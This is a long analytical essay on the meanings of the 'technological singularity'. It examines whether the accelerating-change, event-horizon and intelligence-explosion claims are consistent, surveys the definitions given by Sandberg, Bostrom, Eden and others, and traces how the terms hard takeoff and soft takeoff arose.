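The mathematical point is correct. A function can be finite everywhere and still have a singularity in a weaker sense, a sharp corner. The function |t|, which is t with any minus sign removed, falls steadily to zero and then rises steadily, so its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. An exponential has no singularity even in this weaker sense, because it is smooth and follows the same rule at every date. Vinge's argument did not depend on the exponential having one. In the same talk, he assumed that computing would keep improving exponentially for a few decades, and expected the break to come when this produced minds more creative and intelligent than people.

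### Whether infinity refutes the model

Sandberg complains that the name has led people to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and to dismiss the idea as unphysical. Some economists reject growth equations for the same reason. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen (2007), whom he quotes, required that knowledge never become infinite in a finite time, and that it not have been zero at any finite time in the past. Exponents above 1 break the first condition, and those below 1 break the second. With φ = 0.5 in the table, for example, knowledge was zero a century before the start. Only φ = 1 meets both conditions, so they concluded that knowledge has to grow exponentially.

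Sandberg replies that a model doesn't have to be valid for all time. In Newton's theory of gravity, the force between two point masses becomes infinite as the distance between them shrinks to zero, but astronomers still use the theory to predict the orbits of planets. He thinks a growth model should be judged mainly by how well it fits the past and present. If it becomes infinite at some date, some factor it leaves out will matter before then.

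A worked example supports him. Take the equation with φ = 2, which becomes infinite in year 50, and add a ceiling of 1,000:

X′ = 0.02X²(1 − X/1000)

X now reaches 10 in year 45.1 instead of 45.0, and 100 in year 49.7 instead of 49.5. It then rises from 100 to 900 in about eight months and levels off below 1,000. X no longer becomes infinite, but anyone living through those eight months would still see an enormous and sudden change.

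The objection also proves less than Hakenes and Irmen wanted, because exponential growth in anything physical is impossible in the long run too, even though it stays finite at every date. Sandberg notes that nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually outpaces that.

However, Sandberg's reply does not show that a model will hold until shortly before its infinite date. If the ceiling in the example is 3 instead of 1,000, growth never exceeds 1.5 per cent a year, and nothing sudden happens. Both cases are consistent with the argument that infinity is impossible, which rules out only a literally infinite rate of progress. Sandberg says few people, if any, believe in such a rate. The outcome depends on how early the limits take effect. For world population, they did so when growth was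 2.3 per cent a year and a doubling still took thirty years.

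## Whether the three claims can be true together

Yudkowsky gave only one example of the strong claims contradicting each other, and no argument that the core claims support each other.

The core claims fit together. The intelligence-explosion claim is that if technology can make minds smarter than the smartest people, a feedback loop begins. Accelerating change makes it more likely that technology will get there soon. The event-horizon claim describes the result, a future different in kind from anything before, and the feedback loop adds to the acceleration. But accelerating change only supports the other two claims and doesn't prove them, because technology could keep speeding up for a century without producing a superhuman mind. In that case, the other two claims would have nothing to describe.

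The strong claims are harder to judge because two claims that sound opposed can both be true if they are about different years or different things.

### Smooth curves and runaway growth

Yudkowsky's example is someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. Yudkowsky objects that progress will run faster once minds made of transistors instead of neurons are doing the work. He doesn't say whom he had in mind, but Kurzweil had made a prediction for that year. According to a review on Slashdot, Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted that computers would be as smart as people by 2020, and that no clear distinction between humans and computers would remain by 2099.

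Suppose such minds arrive in 2029 and chips have been doubling in speed every two years. The old curve gives 35 more doublings by 2099, making chips about 34 billion times faster. If the machines design their own chips and each doubling halves the time needed for the next, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, they finish those 35 doublings in about four years. If making each new chip adds a month, they need about seven years, so in both cases chips reach the speed the old curve predicts for 2099 more than sixty years early.

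The extrapolation could also eventually be too high. If physics allowed only 30 doublings, the machines would reach that limit in the 2030s, far ahead of the line extrapolated from Moore's law, which would pass them in 2089.

People took part in every design cycle in Kurzweil's data, and their brains run no faster than they did in 1910. Taking them out removes a delay that the trend has always contained. This answers a reply Kurzweil could make, that faster design is nothing new and the curve needs no correction because his growth model already includes feedback. The change might be slow, as a commenter on the *FAI FAQ draft* argued: automation gradually shrinks the human share of the work, which produces a different growth curve from one where computers reach human level and suddenly take off. A gradual handover would make it hard to say when the old curve stopped applying, but the forecast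 for 2099 would still be wrong.

The conflict is narrower than it looks, though, because it comes from only one of the two parts of Yudkowsky's strong claim. The first part is that each improvement triggers more than one other. If each triggers 1.1 on average and every round takes 3.3 months, the number of improvements per round doubles every two years. This chain reaction is above the threshold, but it is still an ordinary exponential with the doubling time of Moore's law. *Why AI may not foom*, a LessWrong post, similarly treats Chalmers's proportionality thesis as an equation and gets an ordinary exponential as the solution. The second part, which causes the conflict, is that progress speeds up to the timescale of transistors, so the rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential.

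How sharply the growth curve bends depends on how quickly the rounds get shorter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless this time falls rapidly towards zero.

A runaway can therefore follow a smooth curve, though not the old one. Forecasts become less precise, however, because the two curves can be hard to distinguish early on. In the earlier example, growth with an exponent of 1.1 stays within 6 per cent of a plain exponential for fifty years. A forecaster who cannot tell the two apart cannot reliably date events late in the process.

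Both claims can even hold in full if they are about different quantities. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software progress alone could make AI advance faster and faster, even if hardware stayed constant. If factories held chips to their old pace, Moore's law might last until 2099 while software made AI advance ever faster on whatever chips were available. So the 2099 example is a contradiction only if faster designers would speed up the chips too. They probably would, since superintelligent machines would have seventy years to improve the factories, but that is a prediction about engineering, not a logical necessity.

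### Smooth curves and unpredictability

The strong accelerating-change claim allows precise predictions, even about 2099. It conflicts more with the event horizon than with the intelligence explosion, because the strong event-horizon claim rules out predictions of any kind. The strong accelerating-change and event-horizon claims contradict each other if both cover the years after superhuman minds arrive.

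The claims about accelerating change and an event horizon can both be true, because they don't have to cover the same years. Past trends can help us estimate when the singularity will arrive even if we can't predict what happens afterwards. Vinge used a hardware trend to make such an estimate in 1993.

In 2001 Kurzweil extrapolated his curves to estimate that $1,000 would buy the computing power of the whole human race around 2049, and that one cent would buy as much around 2059. He expects superhuman machines well before then, so if the event-horizon claim is literally true and nothing after their arrival can be predicted, these dates are worthless.

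Kurzweil (2005) defends his view in *A singularity q + a* by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, yet the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas very reliably. In the same way, he argues, nobody can tell which company or technical standard will win, but the overall power of information technology follows a dependable trend.

A gas behaves predictably because it contains a huge number of molecules and none of them matters much. If 10,000 independent projects contribute to progress, and each contribution typically varies by as much as its average size, their total varies by about 1 per cent. With only four projects, it varies by 50 per cent. A world run by a few superintelligences would be more like the four projects than the gas, and if a single one were in charge and decided that it had enough computers, the curve would stop. Kurzweil's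 defence therefore works only if many competing minds survive the transition.

Even a correct growth curve doesn't determine most of the future. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) recalls that when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million, which looks identical on a logarithmic plot but had far greater consequences. People disagree even about the effects of growth that has already happened. According to a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), computing power has grown roughly ten-billion-fold, but this "has not fundamentally changed the nature of human existence". Kurzweil would accept the figure but disagree with that conclusion.

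Someone can therefore, without contradiction, predict when superhuman minds will arrive and how their computing power will grow afterwards, while admitting that they have no idea what those minds will invent. They only have to give up the claim that the future after that point is "absolutely" unpredictable.

### Runaway growth and unpredictability

An intelligence explosion looks like the quickest way to reach an event horizon, because it would rapidly produce minds far beyond ours. But forecasting an explosion means predicting what superhuman minds will do. Good's argument starts with a machine smarter than any person and predicts that it will design a smarter one. If predicting a mind takes a mind at least as smart, Good could not have known this. The machine might choose not to, for a reason that would never occur to us, and each later step in the argument requires predicting an even smarter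 mind.

Taken literally, the strong event-horizon claim rules out forecasting a runaway, though a runaway could still happen. "Intelligence will run away" is about the world, while "nobody can predict anything that happens after superhuman minds appear" is about what people can know, so both could be true. But nobody can argue for both, because a good argument for the runaway would be a successful prediction of the kind the second claim rules out. This resembles Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, not the Moore of Moore's law. For example, nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe it", even though it may well be true.

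The event horizon and intelligence explosion claims are compatible if the first is about what machines will do and the second is about how capable they will become. Similarly, someone could forecast Deep Blue's chess rating without being able to forecast its moves. A forecast of an intelligence explosion does assume something about the machines' goals, because they would have to keep wanting to improve, but the assumption is fairly modest since more intelligence is useful for most goals.

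People who prepare for an intelligence explosion have to assume they can predict at least a little of what follows it. Forethought recommends watching for early signs of a software explosion and putting safeguards in place before AI takes over AI research. This advice would be pointless if nobody could predict how any safeguard would affect what happens afterwards.

### The eight combinations

Two of the scenarios in the table below come from Vinge's 1998 replies to his critics. Vinge imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why the singularity had never happened. They might cite "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that software effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware power doubles every two years, software effectiveness rises by only a fixed amount in that time, and attempts to build very large systems keep ending in disaster. *The Curve of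 Capability* proposes a similar rule for animals, in which each step up in ability requires an exponential increase in brain size. The human brain is the obvious exception, since it only about tripled in size over five or six million years while human abilities increased greatly.

Vinge's other scenario is his fictional Slow Zone, whose people look back on our time as the "era of failed dreams".

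In the table, a strong claim counts as true only if the situation it describes comes about. "Smooth curve" means that people can extend the curve of progress past the arrival of superhuman minds, if any arrive, and "unpredictable" means absolutely unpredictable, which is Yudkowsky's literal sense.

| Smooth curve | Unpredictable | Runaway | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | None. Extending a curve past superhuman minds is a prediction about the world after them |
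| True | True | False | None, for the same reason |
| True | False | True | AI improves itself along a known, ever steeper curve, and people know its goals well enough to forecast the broad result |
| True | False | False | Computers get cheaper on schedule, but Murphy's Counterpoint holds and software never becomes superhuman |
| False | True | True | A surprise discovery sets off a runaway that no trend pointed to, and nobody could have foreseen anything about the result |
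| False | True | False | After decades of fits and starts, engineers build one superhuman mind. It cannot or will not build a better one, and nobody can guess what it will do |
| False | False | True | A surprise discovery sets off a runaway, but the builders managed to give the machine their own goals, so the broad result is foreseeable |
| False | False | False | Technology levels off well short of superhuman minds, as in the Slow Zone |

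The two empty rows become possible if either the accelerating-change claim or the event-horizon claim is weakened. If the curve only has to last until superhuman minds arrive, it can lead to an unknowable future, with or without an intelligence explosion. If the future is unpredictable only in detail, the curve can continue after they arrive. For example, growing budgets might carry AI steadily past human level, with little help from self-improvement, while its inventions surprised everyone. Absolute unpredictability is the natural claim to drop, because physical limits rule it out anyway. Every row with "true" in the second column is therefore false, and the other four are all coherent.

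### Whether anyone holds the strong claims

The contradictions matter most if someone holds two of the strong claims at once. Vinge is a poor example of such a person. His 1998 concession was only partial, because his intuition still favoured strict unknowability. But he also enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds, and thought that doing so would be a matter of life and death in a slow transition. He called near-vertical growth only "a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. He also warned readers that his conjectures were not consistent with one another, which he considered natural for scenarios. Yudkowsky listed himself as an advocate of the intelligence explosion in 2007, but in 2013 he described its economics as an open problem.

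Kurzweil comes closest to holding all three claims. In his 2005 answers, he says that machine intelligence will gain access to its own design and improve itself in "an increasingly rapid redesign cycle" until unenhanced people can no longer follow. He dates this to 2045 and says that we find it difficult to see past the event horizon.

But Kurzweil has always made only a weak claim about the horizon. In 2001 he recalled that when he finished his first book in the 1980s, he found it hard to see beyond superhuman machines, but that after twenty years of thinking about it he felt able to. In 2006 he called seeing past the horizon "difficult rather than impossible", and cited Hawking radiation, the faint radiation that black holes are thought to emit, as a way for information to get out. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* he compared the singularity to the infinitely dense centre of a black hole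 instead of its horizon. He admits there that nobody can describe life after the singularity with confidence, but he expects people to enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt. He holds the strong claim about curves and little more than the core claim about foresight, and those are compatible.

All this fits reading the three schools as ideal types, the sociologist Max Weber's term for deliberately pure cases that scholars use to compare messier real ones. One commenter on the *FAI FAQ draft* thought that many versions of the singularity were hybrids of the three, and gave Kurzweil's as an example. On this reading, the contradictions show which combinations to avoid, but not that any leading author holds one.

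Kurzweil's figures are harder to reconcile. His 2001 essay imagines scientists a million times more intelligent than today's and a million times faster, who produce a century of progress in an hour. In 200 hours they would produce 20,000 years of progress, his estimate for the entire twenty-first century. He gives no date for these scientists, but he expects the machine intelligence created in 2045 to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Yet if the rate of progress doubles every decade, as he also claims, progress will be only about 23 times as fast in 2045 as in 2000. He thinks the doublings themselves will speed up, which would raise that figure, but his total for the century still rules out anything like a century of progress an hour.

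He could reply that a billion times more intelligence brings only a few dozen times more progress. But that would mean severely diminishing returns, and the example of the scientists assumes the opposite. Here the smooth curve and the runaway give incompatible predictions for the same quantity over the same century.

Popular accounts contain more of these clashes. In the essay Kurzweil answered in 2006, the technology writer Kevin Kelly describes the singularity as computers building smarter computers in an accelerating loop. He writes that the graph of their intelligence seems to approach infinity, and that it will be "impossible to know anything beyond this threshold". But if superhuman minds are unknowable, they are unknowable as soon as they appear, long before the graph nears infinity. Most of Kelly's graph is therefore a forecast of the behavior of minds that we supposedly cannot know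 anything about.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, uses all three ideas in his short post *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He writes that we are "past the event horizon", calls AI-assisted AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and describes technological progress as "one smooth curve". He also predicts that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, which is hard to reconcile with being past an event horizon if that means a limit on prediction. He may only have meant that there is no turning back, which is also true of a black hole's horizon. Fortune (2025) explained his event horizon as the point "at which AI begins to improve itself", which is the start of an intelligence explosion rather than a limit on prediction.

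Altman's loose use of "event horizon" does little harm to his argument, but his smooth curve has the same problem as the 2099 example. He ends by hoping that we scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". That would require the doubling time to stay the same after machines took over the research, but earlier in the post he writes that if AI lets us do a decade's research in a month, the rate of progress "will obviously be quite different".

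## Surveys of the word's many definitions

Altman's post mixes meanings that other writers had been trying to separate since the 1990s. When the 1998 debate on Vinge's idea drifted towards Yudkowsky's version of the singularity, Hanson complained that he had asked about Vinge's concept in particular, to avoid "this elephant that becomes all things to all people". In later surveys, some writers list everything the word can mean, while others look for something all the meanings share.

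### Two early trios

Sandberg had divided the singularity into three versions by 1998, when the Australian writer Damien Broderick described them in his comment for Hanson's symposium. In the Transcension, people augment their minds or copy them into computers and become something completely different and unknowable. At the Inflexion Point, progress stops speeding up and starts to slow. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which the world becomes too strange for us to predict or understand.

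Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous version because it was the most overwhelming. Discussions of it tended to end with someone saying that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, much as a believer might end an argument by invoking the will of God. The idea also left many people feeling helpless.

Only the Wall matches one of the three main claims. Accelerating change appears only as the climb towards the Inflexion Point, and the feedback loop of the intelligence explosion is absent.

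Bostrom proposed a different set of three meanings at the same symposium. Verticality means that technological progress becomes so fast that its graph is nearly vertical. Superintelligence means that someone creates a superhuman mind. Unpredictability means that nobody could know what follows, a claim Bostrom doubted.

Sandberg later credited Bostrom with being the first to notice the three major groupings, but they match Yudkowsky's schools only loosely. Verticality concerns how fast progress becomes and does not specify whether the curve is smooth enough to extrapolate. Superintelligence could arise without any self-improvement loop. Finney's 1996 message to the Extropians list, which included "runaway intelligence amplification", was closer to Yudkowsky's third school.

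### When only two of the three come true

Bostrom noticed that Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but couldn't tell whether his definition included them all. If progress became nearly vertical and superintelligence arrived, but people could predict much of the result, then either no singularity happened, because unpredictability is part of the definition, or one did and Vinge was wrong about what it would be like. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but thought it worth settling so that people would not talk past one another.

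The word "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable". When physicists split the atom, they said that atoms could be cut, rather than that atoms did not exist, because by then they had other ways of identifying them, such as by weight. The word "singularity" could survive a failed prediction in the same way, but only if people agreed on another way to recognise a singularity.

Definitions of "singularity" don't agree. In 1997, Bostrom wanted to keep the word for hugely accelerated change, whether or not anyone could foresee the result. In his 1998 comment, he considered a world with nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) but no superintelligence. Progress there would be very fast by our standards, but he thought it would still take several years before most things were made that way, and he did not count this as a singularity. A superintelligence without nanotechnology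 might count, because it could still change important features of the world in a very short time.

In 1998, Vinge was left defending a mild claim that did not include speed, although Hanson thought the real disagreement was about timing. If Hanson was right, Vinge had left out the part that made his idea controversial. Kurzweil's definition requires rapid change but not superhuman machines. So each of Bostrom's three parts is optional for at least one leading author.

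Definitions with more conditions produce more of these awkward cases. With three conditions, there are six ways for some but not all of them to hold, and with four there are fourteen. The fourth condition in Transpolitica's definition is unpredictability. John Smart's definition, quoted in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012), requires only one of three conditions: technology becomes fully autonomous in its self-development, exceeds human minds in complexity, or improves itself so quickly that the improvement seems instantaneous to us. He expects the other two to follow soon after. He rejects the further claim that people today could not comprehend what comes next.

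### Sandberg's nine meanings

By 2010 Sandberg had expanded his own trio into a list of nine:

| | Meaning | What happens | Proponents he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| B | Self-improving technology | Better technology makes it quicker to develop still better technology | Gary Flake, a computer scientist |
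| C | Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| D | Emergence of superintelligence | Someone creates a smarter-than-human mind | The Singularity Institute |
| E | Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from what we know now | Vernor Vinge |
| F | Phase transition | The world shifts to a new form of organisation | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist; Valentin Turchin, a systems theorist; Francis Heylighen |
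| G | Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings bigger rewards but less stability, and ends in a crisis | Didier Sornette; Geoffrey West, a physicist who studies cities |
| H | Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve and passes from speeding up to slowing down | The Extropian FAQ, Theodore Modis |
| I | Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a definite date | Few, if any |

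The Wall survives as meaning E and the Inflexion Point as H, while the Transcension comes closest to F.

Sandberg also distinguished singularities by scope and speed. A singularity can be local, when a single system or small group pulls ahead, or global, when the whole economy changes. It can also be fast or slow, on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human life or history. An AI that redesigns itself overnight in one laboratory would be local and on a computer timescale, whereas Kurzweil's singularity is global and slower. Nine meanings, two scopes and four timescales give 72 combinations, though many make little sense.

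Unlike Yudkowsky's strong claims, the nine definitions do not compete with one another. B is a mechanism that could drive A, and C would produce D. But D can also happen without acceleration or feedback, as in a simple model that Sandberg calls "linear takeover" and bases on a sketch by Yudkowsky. If a machine starts at zero and gains one point a year on a scale of intelligence where ordinary people score 100 and the cleverest person scores 105, people will notice little for the first century, because they are poor at telling one subhuman mind from another. The machine will then pass the whole human range in five years, which would look like an explosion to the people watching even though its progress never sped up.

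### Phase transition, complexity disaster and inflexion point

Yudkowsky's three schools cover A, C and E fairly directly. B belongs with accelerating change, D belongs with the intelligence explosion, and I is the extreme case of any runaway process. F, G and H fit none of the three schools.

A phase transition, like water freezing, changes how the parts of a system fit together. Turchin applied the idea to what he called metasystem transitions, in which separate systems come under a new, higher level of control. Single cells became multicellular organisms this way. At first the control mainly coordinates the parts, which later specialise and come to depend on the whole. On this view, some or all of humanity might become a super-organism in the same way.

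Heylighen argues that competition for resources favours technologies and institutions that do more with less. He adds that people leave their solutions where others can find and build on them, which speeds up further improvement and coordinates people who never meet. He expects a global super-organism fairly soon, in which no individual member would have to be smarter than people are now.

Phase transitions can also happen more than once. Hanson modelled the history of the world economy as three periods of exponential growth, which correspond roughly to hunting, farming and industry. The economy doubled every 224,000 years in the first, every 909 years in the second and every 6.3 years in the third. Growth became about 250 times faster at the first transition and 140 times faster at the second. Sandberg classes these transitions as past singularities in sense F, which differs from definitions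 of the singularity as a unique event or as the arrival of superhuman minds.

In a complexity disaster, growth causes the crisis. The clearest example is the model of cities by Bettencourt, West and colleagues, in which each innovation postpones a collapse but the next innovation has to come sooner. The time available shrinks with the city's size N in proportion to 1/N^(β−1), where β measures how strongly size increases output. If β is 1.2, a city ten times as large has 37 per cent less time to find its next innovation. The risk comes from ordinary economic growth and would exist even if nobody built an intelligent machine.

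The inflexion point reverses the usual picture, because it is where acceleration ends. If X is knowledge, K is the most that anyone could ever know and r is a constant, the S-curve follows

X′ = r(K − X)X.

X grows fastest in absolute terms when it reaches half of its maximum, K. If knowledge grows by 5 per cent a year when there is very little of it, it takes about 88 years to go from a tenth of the maximum to nine-tenths. By the halfway point, the growth rate has already fallen to 2.5 per cent, so people who measure progress in percentages would say that the slowdown started long before.

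In this sense, the singularity may already be over in some fields. Sandberg describes David LePoire's analysis of the history of physics. LePoire sorted results into subfields, fitted S-curves to them and put the midpoint of the whole subject in 1925. Modis is an odd proponent of meaning H, since he also wrote *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. He denied that growth would run away, but he forecast a peak in the rate of change, which is a singularity by this definition.

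### The search for a common core

Amnon Eden, a computer scientist, wanted a definition that would fit every serious version of the singularity hypothesis. He and his colleagues began studying the subject in 2009 and found that they could not assess the criticisms because it was unclear which arguments the critics were attacking. In 2012 they compiled a book of essays, *Singularity Hypotheses*, with short rebuttals by known critics. The definition in their introduction left out superintelligence, which they took to be implied. Eden (2016) made it explicit in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, claiming that all careful accounts of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century share three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.

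The formula fits Vinge well, but Kurzweil wrote that there would be no discontinuity, at least mathematically. Eden can include Kurzweil only because Eden uses "discontinuity" so broadly. It can mean a turning point in history that may last hours or decades, the level of intelligence at which IQ scores stop meaning anything, or an event horizon that we cannot see past. Almost any forecast of great change involves at least one of these.

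The formula also leaves out linear takeover, which has no acceleration, and the versions of F, G and H without superintelligence. Eden could reply that those are not careful accounts of a singularity, but he would then be deciding in advance whose accounts count instead of finding what they all have in common.

Eden, for example, counts the physicist Eric Chaisson as a critic of the singularity because Chaisson rejects discontinuity. Chaisson measures complexity by how much energy flows through each gram of a system per second, and finds that it rises from galaxies to living things to aeroplanes. He accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence, but sees no reason to think this step more important than earlier ones in cosmic history. Bostrom's question arises here too, since Chaisson could equally be described as someone who expects the singularity but is not very impressed by it.

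Eden also separates two scenarios that he thinks journalists mix up. In one, AI becomes superintelligent and may threaten humanity. In the other, people become superintelligent by merging with technology, and overcome disease, ageing and hunger. Vinge's 1993 essay allowed for both, and for large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users. The distinction between machines and enhanced people is useful, but Eden's pairing of machines with danger and enhanced people with benefits is doubtful. He warns in the same report that superintelligent beings, whether artificial or posthuman, might be lethally indifferent to ordinary people.

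*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) deals with vagueness differently, by defining a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a strong one, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. The paper argues that the strong definition needs no agreed threshold, because a quantity that goes to infinity passes every threshold. This is true, but physics prevents anything from meeting that definition, so it is not much use for telling whether a singularity has happened. The paper also says that a strong singularity would achieve every other kind, but it would not achieve an inflexion point, which requires growth to slow down.

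Danaylov's popular list has sixteen entries in rough chronological order and a blank seventeenth for readers to fill in, and it doesn't try to find a common core. The first entry is R. Thornton's 1847 complaint about mechanical calculators, in which he wondered whether such machines might one day mend their own defects and "grind out ideas beyond the ken of mortal mind". Thornton wasn't defining the technological singularity, and neither were Samuel Butler or Alan Turing, who come next.

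Among the later entries in Danaylov's list, Kevin Kelly's definition requires the next five minutes to bring more change than the last million years, or about a hundred billion times the average pace. Michael Anissimov, who worked at the Singularity Institute, wanted the word to mean only greater-than-human intelligence that accelerates progress, excluding life extension, nanotechnology and flying cars. Danaylov concludes that we use the term to show, or hide, our ignorance. His list is better evidence of how long people have worried about thinking machines than of how many meanings the word has.

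### What each scheme sorts by

The schemes differ partly because a singularity can be defined by what causes the change, how fast it happens, whether anyone can know what follows, or what the world is like afterwards.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Accelerating change | Event horizon | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 1990s | Outcome, speed and knowability | Only as the climb to the Inflexion Point | The Wall | No place of its own |
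| Bostrom, 1998 | Speed, cause and knowability | Verticality, if progress becomes fast enough | Unpredictability | Superintelligence, without the loop |
| Yudkowsky, 2007 | The argument for each claim | Its own school | Its own school | Its own school |
| Sandberg, 2010 | Cause, speed, knowability and outcome | A, with B as its mechanism | E | C, with D as its result |
| Danaylov, 2012 | Date | Kurzweil, Kelly | Vinge | Good, Yudkowsky |
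| Eden, 2016 | Shared features; then machines or enhanced people | Acceleration | Part of discontinuity | Superintelligence combined with acceleration |

*The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) sorts the debate into theses instead of meanings. One thesis is that an intelligence explosion will happen, and another is that the resulting AI would be unfriendly. This avoids the problem of multiple definitions, but it depends on adopting one meaning, the intelligence explosion, at the start.

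### Whether a school needs an argument

Yudkowsky's test, that a school needs an argument as well as a definition, rules out D and the Extropian FAQ's version of meaning H. But applied to all nine meanings, it admits more than three schools. F passes because Heylighen argues from competition to efficiency to global coordination, and G passes because the city model derives its crises from the way output rises with size. Even H passes in Modis's version, because he derives the slowdown from a general claim about S-curves. These arguments may be wrong, but the test doesn't require them to be right. The test alone therefore doesn't explain why Yudkowsky's essay has three schools and not six. A better explanation is that those three were the most prominent, which is also how Sandberg describes them.

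Yudkowsky's test is also a poor way to choose a definition, though it is a good way to choose what to debate. A definition has to specify what would count as a singularity and doesn't have to give a reason to expect one. Meaning D has no argument of its own, but people who disagree about the cause can use it to ask whether the same event has happened. That is harder with a prediction horizon, which depends on who is forecasting.

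### Whether the disorder rules out serious study

Eden (2016), in *The Technological Singularity*, reports that conflicting accounts have made people doubt whether the term is meaningful, let alone suitable for scientific analysis. Some critics want to drop it, and Bostrom began *Superintelligence* by setting aside the "miscellaneous notions" that people attach to the word.

Biologists study species successfully despite defining "species" in several ways, partly because the definitions agree about most familiar animals. The meanings of "singularity" agree much less. By Hanson's figures, a singularity in sense F has already happened at least twice, whereas sense D requires a mind that no past transition produced. Sense A refers to growth speeding up, while sense H refers to the moment it stops speeding up. The critics are therefore right about the word, since no single investigation could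 establish whether "the singularity" will occur.

The separate claims can be studied. Modis's forecasts had dates, and Hanson's growth periods can be checked against better economic data. But it is risky to use evidence for one meaning to support another. Sandberg notes that historical growth data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because fitting such data assumes that the singularity comes from a large process already under way. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, adds that even the usefulness of the fits is debatable.

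In 2010 he also found a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur. He thought this might be the most important and hardest problem in the field, since it seems to require some understanding of superhuman minds in general. He was less surprised to find few models of predictability, because experts are usually poor at long-term forecasting.

One model that he did find, by Kay Hamacher, shows that a prediction horizon can have a definite length. In it, each period's supply sets the price, which sets the next period's supply. With some supply and demand curves, prices settle down, but with others they become chaotic, and a small error in measuring the market grows exponentially. If the error doubles every period, an initial uncertainty of 1 per cent reaches 100 per cent in just under seven periods. Measuring the market twice as accurately would then extend the forecast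 by only one period.

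## How hard takeoff, soft takeoff and FOOM entered the vocabulary

Sandberg's scheme for sorting singularities by speed and scope organized a debate that had been under way since 1998. People who expected superhuman minds debated how abruptly those minds would move far ahead of ours, and they called this transition the takeoff. A hard takeoff is abrupt and a soft takeoff is gradual. FOOM is slang for a sudden, runaway increase in intelligence, usually within a single AI.

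### Before the terms existed

In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that the change might throw away all the previous rules "perhaps in the blink of an eye". He also cited Greg Bear's fiction, where the major changes take hours. He called this "runaway". Two years later, in *Singular Visionary*, a *Wired* interview with Kevin Kelly, he said that once we had machines as smart as humans, it was "only a small leap" to imagine still smarter ones soon afterwards. He had no special name for a quick or a slow version of the change.

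On the Extropians list, people were more interested in when the singularity would come. Dan Clemmensen predicted in May 1996 that it would happen within a decade, and called himself the most radical person on the list. In October 1997 Yudkowsky disputed that claim, but added that both of them thought the singularity could happen at any time. He considered their speculations about "What Happens Next" much less important than "Getting There".

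The earliest dated use of "hard takeoff" or "soft takeoff" found so far is in Hanson's comment for the 1998 symposium. Hanson wrote that Vinge expected rapidly accelerating progress instead of a "soft take-off" lasting "about a century". He put both phrases in quotation marks, as he did with other words he took from Vinge, who had already discussed the idea in talks and several media interviews. Vinge had therefore probably used "soft take-off" before the symposium to describe a change lasting about a century.

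Other contributors used the verb "take off". The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford imagined a small part of humanity that "takes off beyond view", and Yudkowsky wrote of a feedback cycle that "takes off, on a software level, and doesn't stop". Yudkowsky called a slow process "Horizon" and a fast one "Transcend". In Horizon, technology makes people smarter, and they make better technology, which can go on for a generation. In Transcend, an AI rewrites itself, and the whole process can take a fraction of a second. He treated the two as stages of one history, in which Horizon ends when someone writes the AI that starts Transcend.

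On 12 September 1998, Yudkowsky described enhancing human intelligence as "a Slow Horizon, with a relatively long takeoff time". He said surgical enhancement would take years to prepare and would have to begin in infancy to be really effective. He thought a Slow Horizon was great for stories, but expected AI to bring about the real singularity.

### Vinge's taxonomy of 1998

Hanson had been pressing Vinge about timing. On 7 September Hanson acknowledged that Vinge allowed for a slower transition, which showed that he was a reasonable person, but complained that this was no substitute for an analysis of why the change should take only a few years. Vinge's reply, which Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September, offered a classification instead. For planning purposes, Vinge distinguished three outcomes:

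- The singularity doesn't happen, or nobody can recognise it.
- There is a hard takeoff.
- There is a soft takeoff.

He didn't define the two takeoffs, but he did comment on what might cause them. He thought AI had a "high possibility" of a hard takeoff. Intelligence amplification, the use of technology to make people smarter, might develop slowly and then become explosive, and it could emerge unnoticed from research that didn't seem relevant. He expected a "gentle" takeoff in the scenario of Gregory Stock's book *Metaman*, where humanity and its machines merge into one giant organism. An audience member at a 1982 AI conference had told him that this version had already happened, centuries earlier.

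Vinge then ranked the outcomes by likelihood, though he called the exercise "really foolish". He put first a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution", in which the new intelligence arises from huge numbers of small processors spread across a network. In 1993 he had written that it might seem "as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". He ranked no singularity second, a scenario in which people would never get beyond software engineering and would fail to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification and Metaman tied for third.

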